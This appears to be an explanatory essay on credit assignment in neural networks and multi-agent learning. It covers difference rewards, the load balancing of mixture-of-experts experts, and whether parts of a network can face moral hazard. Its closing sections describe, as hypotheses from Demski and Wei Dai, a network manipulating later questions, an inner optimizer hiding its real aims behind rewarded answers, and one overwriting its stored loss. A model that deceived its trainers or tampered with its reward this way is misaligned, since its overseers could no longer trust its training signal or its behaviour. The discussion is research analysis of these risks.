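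Experiments with real networks show the same effect of size. In *Learning by Competition of Self-Interested Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung (2022) trained networks with two hidden layers (layers between the input and the output). Networks trained with REINFORCE performed best with 16 units in the first layer and 8 in the second, and larger ones did worse, while networks trained by backpropagation, which calculates how each weight affects the result, improved as they grew.

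### Coordinated exploration

If residents talk before voting and most switch to the majority's choice, a resident's vote will usually match the winner. A bad year under Peter will then count against him for nearly everyone.

Chung applies this to a layer of units by connecting them to one another. The units first fire independently. The program then redraws their outputs 25 times, with probabilities that depend on the network's input and on which other units are firing. A parameter c sets how strongly the units influence one another. After the reward arrives, the connection between units i and j changes by αc(r − b)HᵢHⱼ, where H is 1 for a unit that fired and 0 otherwise. If two units fired together before a good result, they become more likely to fire together again.

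Chung tested this on a larger version of the address task, with over a million possible inputs. With 64 units and the best setting of c, 0.25, the network learned much faster than one with independent units. At every size from 8 to 128 units, this type of network also learned faster in the first million trials than a version of backpropagation adapted to on/off units. But drawing the hidden layer's output took 25 times as much computation, and Chung tuned c for each size. The networks also had only one hidden layer, and Chung expects deeper ones to need further work.

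A second version treats the repeated draws as steps of a network that feeds its outputs back into itself. It needed only two draws and reached the best final performance at every size, but it learned only moderately faster than independent units.

Too much coordination is harmful. When c was above 0.25, the 64 units responded too much to one another and too little to the input. In the town, residents who always copy the majority soon find the better candidate, because everyone should vote the same way. But units in a network often need to do different things, and perfect copying would prevent them from learning what each should do.

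The voters can also coordinate after the vote. In *Reinforcement learning with a network of spiking agents*, Aenugu, Sharma and colleagues (2019) let ten small networks choose an action jointly. Networks that favored the chosen action learned from the result in the usual way, and the others learned from it with the sign reversed. A resident who voted for John would become more likely to do so again after a bad year under Peter. Larger populations learned to balance a pole on a cart faster, as did networks in which each unit affected only a few units in the next layer. Aenugu and colleagues describe their tasks as toy problems.

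### Counterfactual rewards

The subtraction that removed the noise in the two examples is a difference reward, an approach that David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer developed. *Compatible Value Gradients for Reinforcement Learning of Continuous Deep Policies* (2015) gives the formula as

Dⱼ = Q(z) − Q(z₋ⱼ, cⱼ),

where Q(z) is the result for the whole system and the second term is the result if agent j had taken a fixed default action cⱼ while everything outside its control stayed the same. The second term doesn't depend on what agent j actually did, so an action that raises Dⱼ always raises the team's result by the same amount.

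In economic terms, a difference reward gives a unit a full marginal share minus a fee equal to what the others would have achieved anyway. If the default is to do nothing, the reward is the output that would be lost by removing the unit, so the team's rewards can add up to more than its output. A firm would need extra money to cover the excess, which isn't a problem for a program because its rewards are only calculated numbers.

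Calculating them can be hard, because the program needs to know what would have happened. Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients (COMA), which Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018, uses a learned estimate. As Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*, explain, a central "critic" learns to predict the team's future reward, Q(s, a), from the state s and all the agents' actions a. Each agent's signal is then

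Q(s, a) − Σ πᵢ(a′|sᵢ) Q(s, (a′, a₋ᵢ)).

The sum averages the predictions for all the actions a′ that agent i might have taken, weighting each by how likely the agent was to take that action and holding the other agents' actions a₋ᵢ fixed. The resident made the same calculation above. The agents need the critic only during training.

The accuracy of the signal depends on the accuracy of the critic. Ten agents with five actions each have nearly ten million possible joint actions, and the critic will be trained on few of them in any given state. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (Castellini, Devlin and Oliehoek, 2020) avoids learning Q by applying the subtraction directly to the reward function when it is known. When it isn't, the method learns to predict the reward instead.

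Researchers now use counterfactual rewards to train language models that work together. In *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) train a "Thinker" that writes out reasoning about a mathematics problem and a "Solver" that reads it and answers. A shared reward would give both the same score for the final answer. The Thinker's reward is instead the pair's result minus the Solver's result when it answers alone. Removing the Solver would leave no answer to compare against, so its reward is a mixture of the pair's result and its result when working alone.

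Li and colleagues prove that this subtraction leaves the average update unchanged if the answer the Solver gives on its own doesn't depend on what the Thinker wrote. The subtraction reduces noise only if that answer's score is a better baseline than zero, and they don't assume it always is.

Their results are mixed. In the main experiment, the counterfactual reward beat the shared one in 13 of 18 comparisons across four models and five sets of problems. On the 500 problems most like the training data, it did better with every model, but by only 1 to 2.2 percentage points, or 5 to 11 problems. With a different training algorithm, it won 7 of 15 comparisons, lost 5 and tied 3. The counterfactual reward also used more computation, since the Solver had to answer twice. This is weak evidence for the method, but the theory predicts the smallest benefit with two agents, because there is only one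 other agent to add noise.

Williams's rule is still the starting point for such work. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026), for example, uses proximal policy optimization, a later variant that limits how much a single update can change the system's behavior.

### Local rewards

Chung's Weight Maximization gives each hidden unit a separate reward without calculating any counterfactuals. The output unit still learns from the real reward. Every other unit receives v · Δv, where v is the list of weights that later units put on its output and Δv is the latest change in those weights. If one of these weights rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the hidden unit receives 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. It also receives 0.05 if the weight goes from −0.5 to −0.6, because the unit's influence has grown in this case too. The method rewards growing influence because later units learn to put large weights on useful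 signals and small ones on noise.

Influence is not the same as usefulness, and the bucket brigade showed how badly a payment scheme can confuse the two. Chung therefore asks when a unit that maximizes its outgoing weights also maximizes the network's reward. Let h be the unit's output and g(hv) the expected reward given that output. On average, the later units change v in proportion to the slope of expected reward, so the local reward is proportional to hv · ∇g(hv). A first-order approximation gives

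hv · ∇g(hv) = g(hv) − g(0) + an error of order ‖v‖².

Here g(0) is the expected reward if later units ignored this unit. It doesn't depend on h, so it doesn't affect what the unit learns. The local reward is therefore roughly a difference reward whose baseline is the expected reward with the unit disconnected.

The error grows with the square of the unit's outgoing weights, so it is largest for the most influential units. Suppose a unit has one outgoing weight v, and its firing changes the expected reward from 0 to v − v²/4.

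| Outgoing weight | What firing adds to expected reward | Local reward, up to a constant |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0975 | 0.095 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |

A weight of 2 is best, so the later unit stops changing it and the local reward is zero, even though firing contributes more than it did at lower weights. Above 2, the local reward would be negative, and the earlier unit would learn to stop firing while firing was still useful. These errors also accumulate through the layers. Chung's remedy is a small penalty on large weights, which improved results slightly in the experiments. The penalty also makes the units compete, because it limits the total weight that later units can assign.

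Chung compared ways of training the hidden units on the larger address task and on three simulated control problems: balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), swinging up a jointed arm (Acrobot), and landing a spacecraft (LunarLander). The networks had 64 and 32 hidden units. The table shows scores averaged over all of training, so faster learning gives a higher score.

| Method | Address task | CartPole | Acrobot | LunarLander |
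|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 0.29 | 164 | −134 | −94 |
| REINFORCE with random pauses in exploration | 0.28 | 364 | −112 | −66 |
| Weight Maximization | 0.81 | 390 | −97 | 111 |
| Backpropagation adapted to on/off units | 0.76 | 421 | −99 | 48 |
| Backpropagation with continuous units | 0.84 | 412 | −92 | 72 |

Weight Maximization beat both versions of REINFORCE on every task and performed nearly as well as backpropagation or better. Unlike REINFORCE, it improved as the network grew. However, the tasks were small, and Chung notes that the method is inefficient for units with continuous outputs, the kind that standard backpropagation trains.

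Designers can also invent local rewards by hand. Ott (2020), in *Giving Up Control: Neurons as Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained networks to balance a pole, where each unit was itself a small neural network. With only the shared reward, networks with one layer needed 7,691 attempts on average, and those with two or five layers averaged 20,000, the limit. Ott then added rewards for firing, for keeping the share of active units near a target, and for predicting which units would fire next, along with a penalty for always or never firing. The averages fell to 1,480, 1,910 and 4,824 attempts for networks with one, two and five layers. However, such rewards may not match the task. A unit can receive a reward for firing without helping to balance the pole, and Ott needed the other terms partly to stop units from firing all the time.

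### Lazy agents

When several agents learn from one team reward, some may end up doing very little. Du and colleagues describe this as complacency and report that researchers sometimes call it the lazy agent problem. Unlike a shirking worker, an idle agent gains nothing by being idle if every member of the team receives the full reward and acting carries no penalty.

Noise can make an agent idle even if it has no motive to be, because an agent that gets no usable signal does not necessarily keep acting at random. Williams notes that under the simplest form of REINFORCE, a unit eventually settles on one action permanently, and by chance it can be the wrong one. If an agent settles on doing nothing, it stops trying the other actions from which it could have learned to do better.

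An accurate reward signal can also lead to idleness. Suppose one warehouse robot has learned to deliver ten parcels an hour. A second, untrained robot would deliver one parcel but get in the first robot's way, so that the first delivered three fewer. Total deliveries fall from ten to eight when the second robot moves, so it learns to stay still. With practice, the pair might have delivered 18. A difference reward would not help, because it would correctly measure the second robot's current contribution as −2. The second robot needs to practice somewhere it can't disrupt deliveries.

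Value decomposition, which Peter Sunehag and colleagues introduced in 2018, is meant to give each agent a clearer signal. Each agent estimates the value of its own actions, and the program trains the sum of these estimates to predict the team's reward. This suits a reward that is a sum, but it can't represent Barto and Anderson's two-unit task, where the reward probability is 0.9 if both units copy or both reverse and 0.1 otherwise. The estimates for the two good pairs of actions would have to add up to 1.8 and those for the two bad pairs to 0.2, but both totals contain the same four numbers. A later method, QMIX, is more flexible because it can combine the estimates with any function that never falls when one of them rises, but it can't represent this task either.

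Real shirking occurs only when effort lowers the agent's own payoff. Suppose a team of ten robots earns a reward of 1 for each delivery, and the designer subtracts 0.2 from the reward of the robot that made it, to account for the battery power it used. If every robot receives a full copy of the reward, the robot that makes the delivery nets 0.8, so it learns to deliver. If the designer divides the reward into tenths, that robot gains 0.1 and loses 0.2, so it learns to stay in its dock, and a clearer signal would only teach it to do so sooner.

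## Expert modules that stop being used: load balancing in mixture-of-experts models

Many large language models contain components that can fall idle much as the untrained warehouse robot did. In a mixture-of-experts layer, a small network called the router scores a set of sub-networks, the experts, for each token, and only the few highest-scoring experts process it. Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, write the layer's output for a token x as

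y = Σ pᵢ(x)Eᵢ(x),

where Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, pᵢ(x) is the weight the router gives it, and the sum covers only the selected experts. A model can therefore hold far more parameters than it uses for any one token. The *Sigma-MoE-Tiny Technical Report* (2025) describes a Microsoft model with 20 billion parameters that uses only 0.5 billion per token, because each layer selects one expert out of 96. Left to itself, however, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts, and the rest learn almost nothing.

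### Joint and individual accountability

Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues (1991), in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, wanted each expert to learn a different part of a task. Earlier systems of this kind had trained the experts on the error of their blended output:

E = (d − Σ pᵢoᵢ)²,

where d is the right answer, oᵢ is expert i's answer and pᵢ is its weight. Each expert then has to correct whatever error the others leave. Jacobs and colleagues replaced this with the weighted sum of each expert's own error:

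E = Σ pᵢ(d − oᵢ)².

Suppose the right answer is 10, and two experts with weights of ½ answer 6 and 12. The blend is 9, which is too low, so the first formula pushes both answers up, including the 12, which is already too high. The second formula pushes the 6 up and the 12 down. It also shifts weight toward the second expert, whose squared error of 4 is below the two experts' average of 10.

The first formula makes the experts jointly accountable, while the second makes each one accountable for its own answer. Alchian and Demsetz's test for team production also distinguishes them. Under the first, ∂²E/∂o₁∂o₂ is 2p₁p₂, so the effect of changing one answer depends on the other. Under the second, it is zero as long as the weights stay fixed, but the experts still affect one another through the weights, because an expert that improves takes weight from the others.

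Jacobs and colleagues used a third formula in their experiments, which gives the largest corrections to the experts that already fit a case best. Mixtures of four or eight experts learned to tell four vowels apart in about half as many passes through the data as ordinary networks, and were equally accurate on new speakers, at 90 percent. In every run, all but two or three experts ended up with a weight of practically zero, which did no harm because two or three simple experts were enough for the task. Idle experts are a waste in a language model, because designers add experts so that each will learn something useful.

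Most current mixture-of-experts layers have gone back to blending expert outputs. Each layer adds up the weighted outputs of its selected experts, later layers process the sum, and backpropagation adjusts every part according to the error in the final prediction. Even when each layer selects only one expert, a token passes through many layers, so the value of one expert's output still depends on the experts selected in other layers.

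### How an early lead grows

Collapse happens in four steps:

1. The experts start with random weights, so one of them happens to do slightly better than the rest on many tokens.
2. The router learns to give that expert higher scores and sends it more tokens.
3. An expert learns only from the tokens it processes, so the favored expert improves faster.
4. Its lead widens, the router favors it even more, and the neglected experts hardly change.

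Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, measured the effect of uneven load in a layer with 256 experts, four of which processed each word. Without balancing, the busiest expert had 17.8 times the average load and processed about 28 percent of the words. The model's perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words it is choosing among, was 39.8. With balancing, the busiest expert had at most 1.47 times the average load, and perplexity fell to about 35.6. A balanced model with only 32 experts reached 39.7, about the same as the unbalanced model with 256.

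The router can't easily correct its mistake. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) points out that a router needs to compare different experts on the same example, but a layer that runs only a few experts never makes most of these comparisons. *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (2026) explains that in layers like DeepSeek's, the router learns only through the weights of the selected experts unless the designer adds a balancing loss. The missing comparisons leave the same gap as in the records of the engineer with two databases. Running the neglected experts on the same tokens would fill the gap, but these experts, like the warehouse robot, need training more than accurate assessment.

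Engineers also want balance because they usually spread the experts over many chips, and all the chips have to wait for the busiest one. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this aim differs from preventing collapse, since good specialization may require uneven use while the hardware runs best with an even load.

### Penalizing imbalance

Shazeer and colleagues summed each expert's weights over a batch of training examples to get its "importance". To penalize uneven importance, they added w × CV² to the training loss, where w is a constant and CV is the standard deviation of the importance values divided by their mean. Two experts can have equal importance even if one processes a few tokens with large weights and the other processes many with small weights, so they added a similar penalty for uneven token counts.

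Fedus and colleagues replaced both penalties with a single one:

loss = α × N × Σ fᵢPᵢ.

N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the fraction of tokens that go to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average probability the router gives it. Without the factor α, the loss is 1 when all the experts have equal shares. If four experts have shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 in both f and P, the loss rises to 4 × (0.49 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01) = 2.08.

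Backpropagation can adjust P but can't adjust f directly, because f comes from a count. Adding probability to an expert raises the loss at a rate of αNfᵢ, which is 2.8α for the busy expert and 0.4α for each of the others. Minimizing the loss therefore shifts probability from the busy expert to the others. Fedus and colleagues found that an α of 0.01 balanced the load quickly without interfering with the main task.

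When f and P are equal, N × Σ fᵢPᵢ equals 1 + CV². Dividing N by this figure gives the number of equally used experts that would give the same concentration of use. In the example, this number is 4/2.08, or about 1.9. In the unbalanced layer of 256 experts, it is about 25, which is consistent with the model performing like one with 32 experts.

Switch Transformers also set a hard limit on how many tokens each expert can process. If 800 tokens arrive at four experts, an even share is 200, and a "capacity factor" of 1.25 sets the limit at 250. An expert that receives 70 percent of the tokens gets 560, and the 310 over the limit skip the layer. In the experiments of Fedus and colleagues, typically less than 1 percent of tokens exceeded the limit.

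The loss does not always penalize imbalance. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) shows that if P is uniform, the loss stays constant however unequal f is. Suppose the router gives one of four experts a probability of 0.2503 for every token and the other three 0.2499 each. If each token goes to the highest-scoring expert, the first expert gets every token, yet the loss is almost exactly 1.

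In the lowest layer of Microsoft's Sigma-MoE-Tiny, one expert received almost no tokens and another received nearly three times its share, even though the load-balancing loss was close to its minimum. To address this, Microsoft had the model use two to eight experts per token in the first eight layers for the first 90 percent of training, then one for the rest.

### Balance within what?

The effect of a quota depends on how much text it covers. Large training runs split each batch into small portions, and most open-source training programs calculated the balancing loss separately for each one. A portion may contain only a few texts of the same kind, such as computer code. The loss then pushes the router to spread code evenly over all the experts, so none can specialize in it. Balancing over a larger, more varied set of texts can let experts specialize while keeping their total workloads equal.

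In *Demons in the Detail*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) counted how often each expert was used over much larger parts of the batch. In a model with 15 billion parameters, counting over 512 texts instead of 16 lowered perplexity from 5.78 to 5.60 and raised the score on a test of school mathematics from 48.1 to 54.3 percent. With the larger counts, many experts were clearly favored for mathematics, which hardly happened when use had to be balanced within each small part of the batch.

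They also checked whether the benefit came from counting more tokens or more varied ones. In a smaller model, they calculated the loss on only as many tokens as a small portion contains, but drew them at random from the whole batch. Perplexity was 8.04, the same as with the whole batch, compared with 8.17 for ordinary portions, so the benefit came from the variety of the tokens.

### Balancing without a penalty

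Experts can also choose tokens, instead of tokens choosing experts. In *Mixture-of-Experts with Expert Choice Routing* (Zhou, Lei and colleagues, 2022), each expert takes the same fixed number of tokens, those with the highest scores for it, so the load is always even. With 800 tokens and four experts, each might take 200. For the same amount of computation, this method gave better results after further training on 11 language tasks. But several experts may take the same token while another token gets no expert (*From Sparse to Soft Mixtures of Experts*, 2023).

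Expert-choice routing has a more serious problem in models that write from left to right. Whether an expert takes a token depends on which other tokens are competing for its places, including later ones, so during training the model can get information about the words it is supposed to predict. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, calculate that a nine-layer model with 16 experts, where each token is processed by two experts on average, could leak about 50 bits per token, more than enough to identify the next one. *Expert-Choice Routing Enables Adaptive Computation in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies the method to diffusion models, which don't have to write from left to right.

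Wang and colleagues, working at DeepSeek, proposed adding a bias bᵢ to each expert's score sᵢ. The layer selects the experts with the highest sᵢ + bᵢ, and after each batch the program updates the biases:

bᵢ ← bᵢ + u × sign(average load − load of expert i).

With a step size u of 0.001, each update lowers an expert's bias by 0.001 if it received more tokens than average and raises it by the same amount if it received fewer. The bias affects only which experts are selected. An expert with a score of 0.50 and a bias of 0.03 is selected ahead of one with a score of 0.52 and no bias, but the layer still weights the first expert's output by 0.50.

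In a model with 1 billion parameters, this lowered perplexity from 9.56 to 9.50 compared with a balancing loss. The busiest expert's load fell from 72 percent above average to 4 percent above. In a model with 3 billion parameters, perplexity fell from 7.97 to 7.92, and the busiest expert's load fell from 52 percent above average to 4 percent above.

The improvement in balance is large, but the gain in quality may not come from the bias itself. Wang and colleagues defined the balancing loss over a single sequence of text but updated the biases using a whole batch. When Qiu and colleagues applied both methods to 512 sequences at a time, the loss gave a slightly better perplexity (8.04) than the biases (8.08).

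The bias method can also fail completely. When Microsoft's researchers tried it with 96 experts and one selected per token, the biases in the lowest layer kept growing until they outweighed the router's scores. One expert then received almost half of all tokens, nearly 40 times an equal share, and another received none. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a large model that stayed well balanced throughout training, but that model combined the biases with a balancing loss within each sequence. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) reports that biases alone did worse than a balancing loss, and that biases with a weaker loss did better.

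### Starved experts and free riders

An idle expert looks like a team member who lets others do the work. But most of the premises behind Holmström's theorem fail here:

| Premise | In a mixture-of-experts layer |
|---|---|
| Several members produce one output | True of the selected experts and of successive layers |
| Each member chooses his effort | False: the router decides which tokens an expert gets, and the expert runs the same calculation on each |
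| Effort is costly to the member | False: the operator pays for the computing, and the expert's training includes no cost of effort |
| A member bears only part of the loss he causes | False: backpropagation bases each correction on the whole loss |
| Pay depends on total output alone | False: backpropagation calculates a separate correction for each selected expert |

An expert goes idle when the router stops sending it tokens. It still processes and learns from any tokens it receives, so the problem isn't withheld effort. Budget breakers, fines and monitors are meant to prevent withheld effort, so they would not help here.

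Assigning credit remains difficult because the correction an expert receives depends on which other expert the router selects. In the earlier example, an expert answers 12 when the right answer is 10. If the router pairs it with an expert that answers 6, the blend is too low and training pushes the 12 up. If the other expert answers 14, the blend is too high and training pushes the 12 down.

Quotas for experts can also interfere with the main goal, as quotas for workers do when an employer rewards only what he can measure. *Rethinking MoE Load Balancing as Feedback Control* (2026) measures how much the choice of expert reveals about the kind of text a token comes from. Each increase in α, from 0.01 to 0.08 and then to 0.4, made the load more even but removed more of this information. Two bias-based methods balanced the load better and kept more of the information. A stricter loss that Microsoft's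 researchers tried closed the loophole and balanced the load much better, but it appeared to reduce accuracy somewhat on a test of general knowledge.

The distortion can occur even when equal use is the right answer. *Provably Learning Mixtures of Linear Experts* (2026) fitted 16 simple experts to data from a known mixture. Encouraging equal use could make training less likely to succeed in the time allowed, even if the true mixture used its components equally. However, *Synergistic Intra- and Cross-Layer Regularization Losses for MoE Expert Specialization* (2026) proves that an arrangement exists in which experts specialize in strictly separate things and still receive equal numbers of tokens, though training may not find it.

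### Games, prices and auctions

Economic ideas fit routing better when experts are treated as scarce resources instead of workers. *Three Phases of Expert Routing* (Mouzouni, 2026) models routing as a congestion game, in which tokens choose experts as drivers choose roads. A token's cost of using expert i is −qᵢ + γμᵢ, where qᵢ is the expert's quality, μᵢ is the share of tokens using it, and γ is the strength of congestion. If tokens choose with some randomness, the equilibrium shares are proportional to exp(qᵢ − γμᵢ). When one of two experts has a quality 2 higher than the other's, it gets 88 percent of the tokens if γ is 0 and 58 percent if γ is 10.

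Mouzouni proves that the game always has exactly one equilibrium, in which every expert receives some tokens. The proof treats the experts' quality as fixed, so it leaves out the feedback from use to training that causes collapse. The game predicted the experts' loads about as accurately as a standard formula without congestion, with average errors of 0.199 and 0.200 respectively.

It was more useful for following a model through training. In the open model OLMoE, the estimated γ rose from about 14 to 36–39, then fell to 8.5. Mouzouni concludes that training favors balance early and quality later. A second model showed a similar rise and a smaller fall. Mouzouni acknowledges that the explanation is partly circular because the quality estimates come from the router's own scores, but the same pattern appeared with three other ways of averaging those scores.

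Mouzouni cites an analysis in which updating DeepSeek's biases amounts to adjusting prices until demand for each expert matches its capacity. *A Theoretical Framework for Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) describes an earlier method that assigned tokens by an approximate auction in every round of training. The bias method makes only one small adjustment per round, so it takes much less computation.

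*MoB* (2025) treats the experts themselves as agents with private costs. They bid for batches of data in a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction, whose payments make honest bidding each bidder's best strategy. This payment rule adds little if a program calculates every bid with a formula its designer chose, because the expert then can't choose to misreport its costs.

Honest bidding would matter if the experts belonged to different companies. *Cost-Aware Mixture-of-Experts Coordination for Model Markets* (2026) studies such a case, in which a broker combines models from independent suppliers. Each supplier bears a cost to take part and is paid only when the router uses its model, so it can have a reason to stay out even if its model would be useful. But each model's parameters stay fixed once it joins, so suppliers have no hidden choice about how well to train their models afterward.

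## Whether parts of a gradient-trained network can face moral hazard

A starved expert in a mixture-of-experts model does little because the router sends it few tokens, and it gains nothing from being idle. Another part of a trained network could face moral hazard only if it met four conditions:

1. It has a payoff of its own.
2. It bears a private cost when it contributes, or enjoys a private benefit when it doesn't.
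3. Its behavior responds to that payoff.
4. What is best for its payoff differs from what is best for the whole.

An apple picker with a share in a common basket meets all four conditions. He values pay and rest, only he is tired by his own work, he slows down when it suits him, and the team would do better if he didn't. Economists also require that his action be hidden. Hiding is harder in a network because a training program can read every weight, but the four conditions determine whether any slacking occurs in the first place.

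### An ordinary weight

A weight is a number that scales the signal on one connection. After the network produces an output for a training example, the program calculates the loss L, a measure of how wrong the output was, and changes each weight w by −η × ∂L/∂w, where η is the step size. Weights therefore change in response to the loss, which roughly meets the third condition. But this formula, like the REINFORCE rule, has no term for the cost of effort, and the network does the same multiplication whether a weight is 0.1 or 10.

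The only sensible payoff for a weight is the negative of the loss, which is the same for every weight. *Deep Learning Games* (Schuurmans and Zinkevich, 2016) models a network as a game in which the players who choose the weights all receive this payoff. Similarly, in one of the games in *Deep Online Convex Optimization by Putting Forecaster to Sleep* (2015), each unit incurs the network's whole error instead of a share of it.

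*Neural networks and games* (2026) proves that networks of two-state neurons governed by an energy function are formally equivalent to games whose players have utility functions. Because the same mathematics describes both, modelling a network as a game doesn't show whether its neurons have interests.

### What backpropagation delivers

Suppose a network's output is w₁w₂, the target is 2, and the loss is ½(output − target)². If both weights are 1, the output is 1 and the loss is ½. The gradient for w₁ is (w₁w₂ − 2) × w₂ = −1, and the gradient for w₂ is also −1. Each weight receives its full marginal effect on the loss. Under an equal split, each would receive −½.

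Balduzzi (2016), in *Deep Online Convex Optimization with Gated Games*, separates each unit's correction in a linear network into two factors. The first is how fast the loss changes with the output, which is the same for every unit, and the second is how sensitive the output is to that unit. Here the factors are −1 and 1. If w₁ were ½ and w₂ were 2, the output would still be 1, but it would be four times as sensitive to w₁ as to w₂, and the gradients would be −2 and −½. In a deeper network, backpropagation calculates these effects one layer at a time, starting from the output.

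In *The Credit Assignment Problem*, Demski describes backpropagation as the correct version of what the bucket brigade attempted. A weight's correction depends only on how changing that weight would affect the loss, unlike the money that parasites collected in the bucket brigade.

Even when each weight is updated according to its full marginal effect on the loss, the combined update can overshoot the target. With a step size of 0.5, both weights rise to 1.5 and output becomes 2.25, above the target of 2. With a step size of 1, both rise to 2. Either change alone would have made the output exactly right, but together they make it 4, and the loss rises from ½ to 2. A stronger incentive would not help, because neither weight changed too little. A smaller step size does help. At 0.25, output goes from 1 to 1.56, 1.92 and 2.00.

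Large networks have a similar problem. In *Batch normalization*, Fleuret quotes Ioffe and Szegedy's 2015 explanation that each layer's inputs keep changing because earlier layers are also learning, which forces engineers to use lower learning rates. Ioffe and Szegedy addressed this by rescaling the signals inside the network during training.

Coordination can also fail through inaction. If both weights are 0, both gradients are 0, so neither weight changes and the loss stays at 2. This resembles the equilibrium in version B where both members do nothing, except that here effort costs nothing. More generally, Schuurmans and Zinkevich prove that for networks with smooth, convex units and no limits on the weights, the Nash equilibria of their game correspond exactly to the points where the gradient is zero, whether or not those points are good solutions.

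### Apparent counterexamples

Some parts of networks look more like shirkers than an ordinary weight does.

| Case | Payoff of its own | Private cost or benefit | Responds to the payoff | Payoff departs from the whole's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit that receives no gradient | No | No | No | No |
| Weight under weight decay | No | Only in appearance | Yes | No |
| Module with its own local loss | Yes | If the designer includes one | Yes | Often |
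| Part subject to selection | Its survival | If it can survive without contributing | Only through which parts survive | Often |

Many networks use rectifiers, units that pass on a positive signal and output zero otherwise. Balduzzi points out that a rectifier receives no update from an example on which it is inactive. If it is inactive on every example, it never changes. The zero gradient is accurate, since a tiny change to the unit's incoming weights would not affect the output. Inactivity also spares the unit no effort, so the unit is not shirking.

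Engineers can also withhold gradients on purpose. *Game-Theoretic Gradient Control for Robust Neural Network Training* (2025) treats layers as players and the gradient as a utility signal that each layer passes back to the previous one. Its method randomly deletes parts of that signal. A layer then learns from less information, but it doesn't acquire a separate payoff.

Weight decay, which adds a penalty for large weights to the loss, can resemble a cost of effort, but it doesn't create moral hazard. In the two-weight example, a penalty of 0.05(w₁² + w₂²) makes training settle at an output of 1.9 instead of 2, which resembles shirking. But an output of 1.9 minimizes the loss plus the penalty, as the designer intended, for a total of 0.195. To create moral hazard, the designer would have to train each weight on its own full penalty but only half of the loss. Output would then be 1.8 and the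 total would be 0.200. Backpropagation doesn't divide the loss this way. Schuurmans and Zinkevich avoid the appearance of a private cost by representing such penalties as limits on which weights a player may choose.

Local losses, by contrast, can create a real conflict. *Seeking Next Layer Neurons' Attention for Error-Backpropagation-Like Training* (2023) trains each neuron's incoming weights to maximize the size of its outgoing weights, following the same reasoning as Chung's Weight Maximization.

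The two-weight network shows how such a payoff can keep the output from reaching its target. Suppose the first unit sets w₁ to make w₂ as large as possible after the next update, while w₂ follows the gradient of the real loss. The update adds η × w₁(2 − w₁w₂) to w₂. When w₂ is 1, this increase is η if w₁ is 1, 0.75η if w₁ is 1.5, and zero if w₁ is 2, the value that makes the output correct. The first unit therefore keeps w₁ at 1. As w₂ grows, the unit lowers w₁ to 1/w₂, so the output stays at 1, half the target, indefinitely.

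This unit meets all four conditions. Its payoff is higher when it leaves an error for the next weight to correct. Chung's method has a related flaw, because its local rewards only approximately match the network's reward. In both cases, the designer created the conflict and can remove it by changing the payoff.

*Competition, stability, and functionality in excitatory-inhibitory neural circuits* (2025) also gives neurons a private cost. Each neuron minimizes the cost of its interactions plus the cost of its own activation, and the resulting equilibrium need not be the best configuration for the circuit. These neurons can also meet all four conditions, but each follows its own objective instead of the gradient of a shared loss.

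Selection can have similar effects even if no part adjusts its own behavior, as the bucket brigade's parasites showed. Deleting the smallest weights from a trained network is a milder form of selection. It favors large weights, but ordinary training does not enlarge a weight to protect it from deletion, because the gradient contains no term for survival. If a program repeatedly copied the surviving parts with random changes, parts that were good at surviving could accumulate whether or not they were useful.

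### Partial agency

Demski found something close to free riding in ordinary training. In *Partial Agency* (2019), an essay he describes as very rough intuitions, he asks whether a network that learns to answer questions would also learn to manipulate later questions to make them easier.

Suppose some pattern of weights gives a worse answer to one question, adding 1 to the loss, but thereby makes the next question easier, reducing the loss by 5, for a net reduction of 4. The training program treats the second question as given, so it calculates how the weights affected the second answer but ignores how the first answer affected the second question. The manipulating pattern is therefore penalized for the extra 1, while the credit for the easier question goes to whichever patterns answered it well. Demski calls these other patterns parasites. Manipulation could survive if the same weights both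 created the opportunity and exploited it, but patterns that exploited it without giving the worse first answer would tend to displace them.

The manipulating pattern resembles a team member who bears the whole burden of his effort but shares the benefit. Here the designer welcomes free riding, because the designer wants accurate answers rather than easier questions. Demski calls optimizing through only some channels of influence "partial agency". He tentatively thinks that learning produces partial agents by default because it usually divides experience into separate episodes. Reinforcement learning is less restricted because it credits actions for rewards that arrive later.

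In his essay on credit assignment, Demski conjectures that a system that learns to act must get the direction of its updates from a component that has learned to predict how good each situation is. The system has no right answer to move toward, whereas one that learns to predict can compare its prediction with what happened. He acknowledges that methods like REINFORCE work with noisier estimates, at least when similar situations recur, and that evolution learns directly from reproductive success.

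If Demski is right, many learning systems need two components with different aims, one seeking accuracy and the other seeking high predicted value. Such a system meets the first, third and fourth conditions by design. It doesn't meet the second, because working harder doesn't make either component worse off. Demski worries that practical aims could corrupt the predictor, so that it stops giving reliable directions.

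### A part that pursues a goal

Training might also produce an inner optimizer, a part that itself searches for ways to achieve a goal. Demski says his argument about manipulation does not rule this out. Once such a part exists, the updates may all pass through one coherent structure, and other patterns may lack the information to free ride on its plans. The inner optimizer could also give the answers that training rewards while having quite different aims.

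In a reply to Demski, Wei Dai suggested that an inner optimizer might even seek a low number in the memory location that stores the loss. It would answer questions well until it found a way to overwrite the number. Another reader thought this unlikely, because training would favor simple goals over ones that require a detailed model of the computer. Demski's argument does not settle which goals training tends to produce.

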